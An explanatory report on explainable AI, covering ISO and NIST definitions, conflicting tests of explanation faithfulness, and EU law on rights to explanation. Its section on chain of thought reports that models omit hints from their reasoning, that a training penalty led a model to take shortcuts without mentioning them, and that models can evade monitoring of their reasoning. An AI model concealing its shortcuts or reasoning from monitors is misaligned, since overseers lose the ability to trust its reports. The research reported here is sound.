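The taxonomy lists what to consider when choosing a method. The last column below shows what the bank might decide for its refusal letters.

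| Group | Properties | The bank's choice |
|---|---|---|
| What people need | The audience's expertise, the activity the explanation is part of, and its scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path and explicitness | A customer without training who may appeal; one decision; every fact that could be wrong |
| Form | Numbers, pictures, text, structured information, examples or interactive tools | Text |
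| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, or a design suited to the task | An inherently interpretable model |
| Constraints | How generally the method applies, how much transparency it requires and how to display the result | Access to the rule; one printed page |

This is much more detailed than the three dimensions that Sheh and Monteath proposed, and a bank that worked through it would be less likely to forget something important. The category of empirical analysis is wide enough to include error analysis and *ablation* (removing part of a system to see what changes). A bank that studied where its model goes wrong would therefore be using a method of explainability, even if it never explained a decision to anyone. Fairness frameworks are outside the specification's scope, although ISO/IEC agrees that they can help people understand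 a system.

The taxonomy classifies explanations without ranking them. Two banks could make opposite choices in every row and both follow the guidance.

### NIST's four principles

NIST took a different approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Instead of defining a word, NIST (2021) set out what an explainable system should do:

- **Explanation:** it delivers evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
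- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand its explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect the process by which it generated the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** it operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The third principle is the clearest difference from TS 6254. The letter about missed payments fails it if the network used the applicant's postcode, however well the letter fits the bank's policy. The rule about homeowners also fails it, because the rule reproduces the network's decisions by a different process. NIST's principles are stricter on this point than DARPA's definition and the FAT/ML principles, neither of which explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful.

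Because accuracy and meaning are separate principles, a bank can satisfy one and fail the other. "I and (P or G)" is accurate but may mean nothing to the applicant. When NIST published a draft of the principles, Jonathon Phillips, who helped write them, said in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with a different background.

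The fourth principle is closer in purpose to DARPA's requirement that a system convey its strengths and weaknesses than to explanation in the ordinary sense. The bank's rule is readable but does badly on this principle, because a clerk has to enter "yes" or "no" for stable income. A self-employed applicant's income may be neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable, yet the model decides as if there were no doubt. To meet the principle, the bank would have to let the model pass such cases to a person.

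NIST's principles don't set numerical thresholds. "Sufficient confidence" could mean 60% or 99%, and two people could disagree about whether an explanation is understandable. When NIST released the draft in August 2020, it described the principles as a way to judge how explainable decisions are, but also said it wanted to stimulate a conversation. They are more useful for starting a conversation than for judging explainability, although they do establish that an explanation can fail by being false.

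### Why nobody can pass or fail

"TS" stands for Technical Specification. ISO publishes one when a subject is still developing, or when experts can't yet agree on a full International Standard but may later. People can use it straight away, and their experience helps ISO decide what to do next. A Technical Report, such as the 2020 document on testing, ranks lower still and only provides information.

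The difference affects how standards bodies adopt the two documents. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a full European Standard in June 2023, and their members had to withdraw any conflicting national standards by the end of that year. But Danish Standards (2025) published TS 6254 with the status of "DS-information". In the United States, the standards committee INCITS (2026) adopted the text of TS 6254 unchanged.

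A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but TS 6254 has no pass mark because it describes methods and gives guidance on when they apply. A related standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines *attestation* as a statement that somebody has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. The definition of explainability in TS 6254 gives an inspector very little to check, because it doesn't specify which audience has to comprehend the reasons, how many people in that audience have to, or how anyone would know that they had.

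Companies can be certified to a different AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. BSI names KPMG Australia as one certified company. If the bank were certified, the applicant would know something about its procedures, but not whether she will understand its letter or whether the letter is true.

In 2024 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes standards, published 2894, a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. This too is guidance. Its more ambitious P2976 project aims to set mandatory and optional requirements for recognising a system as explainable, with separate categories for partial and full explainability. The "P" marks a project, not an approved standard. If the IEEE finishes it, and the requirements are precise enough to test, it could provide a way to decide whether a system qualifies as explainable, which the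 ISO and NIST documents lack.

ISO is revising some of its vocabulary, but there is no sign that the meaning of explainability will change soon. TS 6254 is still in its first edition, and INCITS listed no amendments to it in August 2026. An amendment to 22989 will add terms for generative AI, according to DIN (2025), the German standards body. The European version of that amendment is forecast for publication in March 2027. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025.

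### The case for words without numbers

ISO/IEC has a reasonable case for publishing a standard that nobody can fail. It argues in 22989 that shared concepts help a wider range of people understand and adopt AI, and let buyers classify and compare products. It adds in 12792 that a shared vocabulary helps people from different backgrounds understand one another. That standard is also meant to be a basis for more specific ones, for a particular technology, industry or region. A hospital and a bank, for example, could then set different requirements using the same terms.

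A universal threshold might also do harm. If ISO required every explanation to name at least three factors, the bank would have to pad the applicant's letter, because only two factors account for her refusal. A poorly chosen threshold is also hard to remove once companies have built products around it.

The argument depends on a shared vocabulary, which the standards bodies don't have among themselves. A buyer can't compare two "interpretable" products if one supplier follows the 2020 report and the other follows NIST. Both suppliers have to cite the same document, and for explainability, citing "ISO" without naming a specific document is too vague.

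The narrower terms in TS 6254 are more useful than its definition of explainability. For example, the bank's contract could require local explanations that give rationales, not justifications, and have a *behavioural accuracy* of at least 95%. An inspector could probably measure behavioural accuracy, which ISO/IEC defines as the "adequacy" between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions.

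Analyst A's imitation, "approve if I and P", is wrong about one of the eight kinds of applicant, so its accuracy is 87.5% if each kind counts equally. But if only one real applicant in 100 is of that kind, it is right about 99% of the people who apply. The imitation fails the contract by the first measure and passes by the second, and the definition would still need to specify which to use.

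## How the lack of a shared definition affects evaluation

Analyst A's imitation of the imaginary bank's model is 87.5% accurate by one count and about 99% by another, although both counts measure agreement with the model's decisions. Researchers who evaluate explanations have a more basic disagreement about what to measure. Some think an explanation must be true of the model, some think it must be useful to a person, and many want both. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so nobody can check a claim that one method "explains better" than another without first choosing a standard.

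### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of interpretability into three levels, according to how closely each resembles the work the explanation is for.

| Level | Who takes part | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing real work | Loan officers decide applications with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Paid volunteers read the explanations and predict the model's decisions |
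| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the conditions in each explanation, or compares it with the model |

Tests with experts give the best evidence, because they measure what the system is supposed to achieve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend including explanations written by people as a baseline. For example, the bank's automatic explanations might help loan officers a little, but less than a note from an experienced colleague would. Experts' time is expensive, so researchers may have to shorten the task or use lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit.

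Automatic tests are cheaper still. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the measure reflects something people need. For example, counting the conditions in a rule is a good test if people understand shorter rules better, but experiments have to show that first. They also accept automatic tests when a method isn't ready for people to try, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

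To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a huge table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each entry records how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could look for patterns in the table and predict which method would suit a new task. But each entry requires an experiment with experts. Even DARPA's large user studies couldn't have filled in much of the table, because the teams worked on different problems.

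### Does the explanation change when the model does?

One automatic test requires very little agreement about what an explanation is. The tester destroys what a model has learned and checks whether the explanation changes, as it should if it describes what the model had learned.

Suppose the bank's letter-writing program lists every fact on which an applicant has a "no". Its letter to the refused applicant lists her missed payments and lack of a guarantor, which happen to be the sufficient reason for the refusal. But the program never uses the model, so it would write the same letter if the bank replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

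Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for this fault in methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They used a large network that classifies photographs and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and ran two tests:

- **Random parameters.** They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original.
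- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. It got more than 95% of the training images "right" but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the second test with CT scans. If assigning diagnoses to the scans at random doesn't change an explanation, it can't have explained anything about how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

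| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output | Maps changed substantially: passed |
| GradCAM, which highlights broader regions using one of the network's later layers | Maps changed: passed |
| Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM | Maps hardly changed when the parameters were random: failed |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | Mixed |

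The mixed results show how easily a picture can mislead people. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the large network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. But the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it. These methods multiply a quantity computed from the network by the pixel values, or nearly do so, and the photograph therefore shows through even if that quantity is random.

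Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a map may well conclude that the network relied on the bird, but the edge detector's output would give the same impression.

Failing these tests is strong evidence against using a method to debug a model. Passing proves much less, because any method whose output changes with the network's parameters would pass, even if the output were meaningless. Researchers still use the tests to rule out methods whose output doesn't depend on the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, for example, describes a 2025 image classifier whose designers randomised its parameters and checked that its maps changed.

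People can reject some bad methods without a shared definition, but the lack of one causes more trouble when they have to choose among the methods that remain.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this choice arises. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist had seen a tool list bankruptcy as a reason to deny a loan while another tool listed it as a reason not to.

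Nearly all the interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable. They compared which features came at the top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (features in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*

Suppose one tool lists the top three reasons a loan was refused as debt, income and age, and another lists them as income, debt and postcode. The lists share two features, so feature agreement is 2/3. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

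The researchers compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. LIME and a version of SHAP were among the six, and the other four were based on gradients. The results varied enormously:

- For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders.
- Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants. Those records had 20 facts each, which allows many more possible rankings.
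- For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- For photographs divided into large segments, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which means almost no relationship.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7%. In about a third of cases, they preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, without referring to the explanation shown. In another third, they chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition, which is a test of plausibility.

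The paper also reports that 12 of 14 people (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their everyday work or described no way to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, such as using the method that was easiest to implement, and five described no solution. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession, though it would be surprising if the problem were rare.

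A disagreement doesn't always mean that one of the methods is wrong. Imagine a lender that calculates

score = 3 × years in current job + years as a customer

A customer has been in her job for one year and with the lender for five. The gradient method gives the weights, 3 per year in the job and 1 per year with the lender, so it ranks the job first. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by her number of years, giving 3 for the job and 5 for her time with the lender, which reverses the order. Both answers are correct, because the gradient method measures how much another year would add to her total score, while gradient × input measures how much each fact contributed to it.

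Krishna and colleagues suspect that explanation methods disagree more about complex models because the methods are more likely to make different errors on them. That is plausible, but the study's measures of disagreement can't separate errors from correct answers to different questions.

### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

When explanations disagree, an obvious step is to test which is more faithful. A popular test, called *deletion*, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change quickly.

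A model usually needs a value for every input, so researchers who remove a feature have to replace it with something. If they use zero, removing the customer's five years with the lender lowers her score by five points, and removing her one year in the job lowers it by only three, so gradient × input does better. If they instead add the same small amount to either feature, changing her time in the job moves the score three times as far, so the gradient method does better.

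Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this result for models that, like the lender's, multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. When the test replaces inputs with zero, the best methods include gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. When it adds random noise to them, the best methods are the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it.

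They found the same problem in a large image classifier. They tested over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs, replacing the most important pixels with substitutes such as noise, a single colour or shuffled pieces of the picture. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. A researcher who wanted a new method to rank highly could therefore look for a replacement that favoured it.

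A related test, *insertion*, starts with an image in which every pixel has been replaced and restores the original pixels, most important first. It gave much more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the photographs the network had learned from. Methods may score well mostly because they quickly make the image look normal again, whether or not they identify what the network uses.

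Each replacement they tested either removed information well but produced strange images, or kept the images realistic but left information behind. They designed a new replacement for each model that improves on this trade-off, but researchers would still have to agree to use it.

Even people who agree on the replacement can choose tests that measure different things. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether removing the features that an explanation identifies changes the output, and *sufficiency* measures whether those features alone are enough to produce it. At the bank, "removing" a fact could mean replacing it with one in the applicant's favour.

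| Explanation of a refusal | Comprehensiveness: improve only the named fact | Sufficiency: improve everything else |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed payments", to the applicant with a stable income, missed payments and no guarantor | The bank approves her, so the explanation passes | The bank approves her, so the explanation fails |
| "You have no stable income", to a man with nothing in his favour | The bank still refuses him, so the explanation fails | The bank still refuses him, so the explanation passes |

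She would have been accepted without her missed payments, but they weren't enough on their own for a refusal. His lack of a stable income was enough, but he would have been refused even with a stable income because his payment record and lack of a guarantor were also enough. A method that names one fact in each letter could be judged faithful or unfaithful in either case, depending on the test.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier research by Tomsett and colleagues, in which a method that came first on one measure of faithfulness often came last on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Reporting disagreements is more honest than reporting only the best score, but a bank choosing a method still won't know which score to believe. Researchers usually can't check the scores either. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, they rarely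 know a model's true attributions, so most measures only compare methods with one another.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that these tests share an idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. All of them require an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. To turn this into a test, somebody has to specify:

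- what the explanation claims, for instance that a fact was necessary or that it was enough
- which changes to the input to examine
- how to combine the results into one score

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing tests each correspond to a different choice of these three things. Two people who make the same choices can get the same verdict, as they could with a formal definition. But the meaning of "faithful" doesn't determine which choices to make, so they have to consider what the explanation is for.

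Their main example is the notice in which a US lender gives its principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a form of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose risk score is higher for these reasons:

| Reason | Effect on risk score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history and heavy use of credit | +4, but only when they occur together | +2 each |
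| Late payments | +3 | +3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +2.5 | +2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either her credit history or her use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the notice. If the lender had recorded her use of credit incorrectly, the notice wouldn't prompt her to check it.

The lender could instead rank each fact by what would happen if only that fact changed. This works here but fails in other cases. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute the penalty to neither.

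Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the rankings, but they conclude that the lender should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because she wants to know where she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this comparison, although their illustration used a stronger profile.

This is a convincing account of why the tests conflict, and it makes truth harder to separate from usefulness. Every row in the table is true of the lender's model, so people have to decide what the applicant needs before they can choose which true statements to judge the notice by.

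### What happens when people use the model

Tests with people can conflict as well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total to test whether simple, visible models help people in the ways researchers expect. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the convenient results.

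Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model worked through 12 more. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then made their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

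People who saw the formula with two facts were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions significantly more closely than other participants did, even though following them would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

The second experiment replaced New York's prices with more typical American ones and had much the same results. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula were better at correcting mistakes than those who saw one in the earlier experiments. This suggested that the formula had been distracting people from the apartments. In the fourth, the researchers therefore warned some participants about the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing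 the formula essentially disappeared.

These results make it hard to justify a single score for interpretability. People were best at predicting the model when they could see its short formula, but they were better at catching its mistakes when the formula was hidden, at least if they had no warning. Both abilities are reasonable goals, and DARPA wanted both.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied lay people who were new to the model, so the results may not apply to a loan officer who has used a model for years. The mistakes also concerned unusual apartments, not an obviously bad rule. The experiments don't refute the claim that a readable model could let a doctor notice that it treats asthma as a sign of lower risk, but they are a good reason to test that claim instead of assuming that a visible model always helps.

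Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave supporting details for its answers, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself.

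By DARPA's standard, the supporting details alone didn't produce appropriate trust. But the experiment doesn't measure whether the details were faithful, since a detail can support an answer without reflecting how the model reached it. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study as a case where faithfulness may be unnecessary, because the user only needs to know whether to rely on the answer.

### Is a language model's written reasoning an explanation?

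Many language models write out their reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before they answer. It is hard to establish whether this text explains the answer, although it seems to be what people wanted from explainable AI, since it is in ordinary language and addresses the particular question someone asked.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer. Barbiero and colleagues ran a test of this general kind and found that Qwen2.5's output depended mostly on something other than its written reasoning.

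Researchers can also add something to the question that influences the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a language model reviews a loan application, and someone has added a note that the branch manager wants the customer to get the loan. The note leads the model to write a flattering account of her income, which leads it to recommend approval. Changing the account would change the recommendation, so the reasoning passes the first test. But it never mentions the note, so it fails the second. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that researchers have proposed several incompatible notions of faithfulness for written reasoning.

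Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used the second kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor believed a certain answer was correct. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than those in use now, so the exact figures are poor evidence of how current models behave.

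Leaving out a hint isn't always a fault. People also select what to mention when explaining something, and a student checking a proof may not care what suggested it. But reasoning that omits the branch manager's note is useless to an auditor who wants to know whether the note affected a loan, however sensible the rest sounds.

Training can make this worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model only by its reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

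The accident resembles fairwashing, but nobody intended to deceive. It also supports Lipton's worry that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people will get plausible but misleading ones. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A readable chain of thought can still be valuable. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve a problem without it.

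Whether a model's written reasoning counts as an explanation depends on the definition. It can easily satisfy a definition that requires only something a person can understand. Under NIST's principle of explanation accuracy, it counts only if it correctly reflects the process that produced the answer, and nobody can establish that by reading it.

### How people evaluate explanations now

Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 papers, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that researchers have put more effort into inventing methods than into deciding how to judge them.

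| What the papers claimed to do | Share |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Run a study with users | 11% |

More than half the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but they may have tested different things. If one paper used deletion with black pixels and another used sufficiency, their results wouldn't be comparable.

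Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining models after training. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. As many had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. Respondents could choose more than one answer to most questions, including how they had evaluated whether explanations were correct:

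- 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge
- 38.2% ran sanity checks suited to their subject
- 35.3% used a quantitative measure
- 11.8% ran a user study
- 23.5% didn't evaluate correctness, and most of these assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned something true about the world. It is a poor test of the explanation's faithfulness to the model, because an accurate explanation of a bad model should look wrong to an expert.

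People had also chosen their methods largely for convenience. About 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and only 29% cited support from rigorous research. Yet 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% said moderately. These answers don't show whether the explanations were useful or people only thought so because they hadn't checked them.

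These figures have limitations. The survey of papers recorded what the papers claimed to do, not whether they did it well, and it left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A smaller check of two other conferences, on computer vision and language processing, found user studies in nearly 20% of papers but even fewer formal definitions. Of the 34 respondents, 70.6% worked at universities, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

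Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for future papers:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that matches its goal, instead of relying on a convincing picture?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the explanations with people in the setting where they will be used, or with a measure that has been validated for that task?

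Experiments with people can show whether an automatic test measures something they need. Suppose the bank wants explanations that help loan officers catch bad recommendations. Researchers could first test whether officers catch more of them when the explanations score higher on sufficiency. If they do, the bank could use sufficiency for routine checks and run experiments with officers only occasionally. If they don't, a high sufficiency score would be irrelevant to that job, however precise it was.

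Even with the checklist, two teams could define different goals, test them properly and have no way to say whose method was better. But a reader would at least know that the teams had answered different questions.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider objections to putting foundations first. One is that current methods may be too flawed to build theories around. They reply that they want clear goals and tests that future methods could also use, not only theorems about existing methods. Another objection is that inventing methods gives practitioners something useful sooner. They accept that this can happen and don't want research on methods to stop, but they think that neglecting the foundations wastes effort on approaches that lead nowhere.

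One objection is that definitions may come after methods. Deep learning worked long before anyone had a good theory of why, and explainability could develop in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because people could measure improvements in models' predictions, whereas explainability has no equivalent measure.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" suggests that explainability research can make progress without a complete definition. Adebayo and colleagues needed agreement on only one requirement, that an explanation of a trained model must depend on its training, to show that some popular methods failed. Deep learning also progressed without a theory, although its researchers had a formal definition of accuracy. Explainability researchers could similarly agree on how to test whether explanations help loan officers catch mistakes, and compare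 methods for that purpose, while they continue to argue about what an explanation is.

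## How the lack of a shared definition affects regulation

Data protection, AI and credit laws already require companies to explain certain decisions or to make a system's outputs interpretable, although researchers haven't agreed on what an explanation is and the laws don't formally define either idea. The wording of each law still determines what a bank, for example, has to tell an applicant it refused, and whether anyone could show that the bank had told her too little.

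### The dispute over a right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions that a company makes about someone by computer alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

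The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful" or "logic". A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but, unlike its articles, isn't legally binding.

The GDPR requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions but doesn't define the phrase, so lawyers disagreed about whether the law created a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it didn't, because legislators had left the right out of the binding articles and a company could describe its system's logic in general terms before deciding anything. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

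Timing made it harder to settle what companies must explain. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the same legal wording covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data and what they can ask for later, even after a decision. When someone applies to a bank, for example, the bank can only explain how its model works in general. After a refusal, it could explain why the model turned that applicant down, but the wording of its duty is the same.

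In guidance revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities told companies to find "simple ways" to give the rationale or the criteria for a decision, but said they didn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Bordt and colleagues thought this left a lot of doubt about what companies had to do. On the narrowest reading, a bank could have complied by listing income, payment records and guarantors on a web page as factors it considers, and sending an applicant the link.

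### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the main point in the applicant's favour. A mobile phone company had refused the applicant, an Austrian woman known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrets protected anything more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the law. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the agency had already said enough, so CK received nothing more.

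CK challenged the city in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get at least the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had already received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the agency had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

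The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people like CK "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a way that lets her understand which of the data it used. Having a complicated system doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

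The Court ruled that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to explain how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't use the term or specify how to choose the changes.

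The words "actually applied" are important. Bordt and colleagues report broad agreement before the ruling that the GDPR required companies to be able to justify automated decisions, which isn't the same as revealing how a system reached them. If a neural network refused the applicant because of her postcode, a letter that mentioned only her missed payments and lack of a guarantor would arguably satisfy ISO's 2025 specification, but it wouldn't describe what the bank actually applied.

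The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule under which trade secrets generally overrode the right to information. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

The ruling did less to help people check explanations. The Austrian court had warned that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone being able to tell. The Court of Justice replied that CK could check her personal data under another part of the same article, and that if the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had told her about, it would have to explain the difference. But the Court didn't require the agency to give her enough information to test the explanation herself.

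In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A bank that relies heavily on an agency's scores therefore can't exempt those scores from the rules on automated decisions by having a loan officer sign the refusals.

### Two duties in the AI Act

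The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate requirements for interpretation and explanation. If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, the system must be transparent enough for bank staff to interpret its output, and a rejected applicant can ask the bank for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act defines many terms, but not "interpret" or "explanation".

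*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, which covers staff who use AI systems, requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system. If the imaginary bank bought its model from a supplier, the bank would be the deployer, and the supplier would have to provide instructions, including information on the model's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it might cause harm.

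This is close to DARPA's definition, which concerned people who rely on a system and need to know its strengths and weaknesses. The phrase "interpret a system's output" is also close to what NIST means by interpretability. A bank could know that "refuse" means a high risk of default, and how often that prediction is wrong, without knowing how the model works.

However, the same article uses the word "explain". Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A separate requirement covers information that helps deployers interpret the output. The article doesn't specify how explaining an output differs from interpreting it, or when the first requirement is "applicable".

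If interpreting an output means tracing how the system got from the input to the output, banks won't be able to use opaque neural networks for credit scoring once the article applies. Most banks could still use them if it means knowing what the score indicates. Bordt and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, thought the second kind of reading more likely but noted that some people saw an obligation to make systems explainable. They asked legislators to clarify this. The final version of the sentence is almost the same as the draft, but it says "deployers" instead of "users".

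Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is closer to the FAT/ML principle, because the bank owes the explanation to the person affected.

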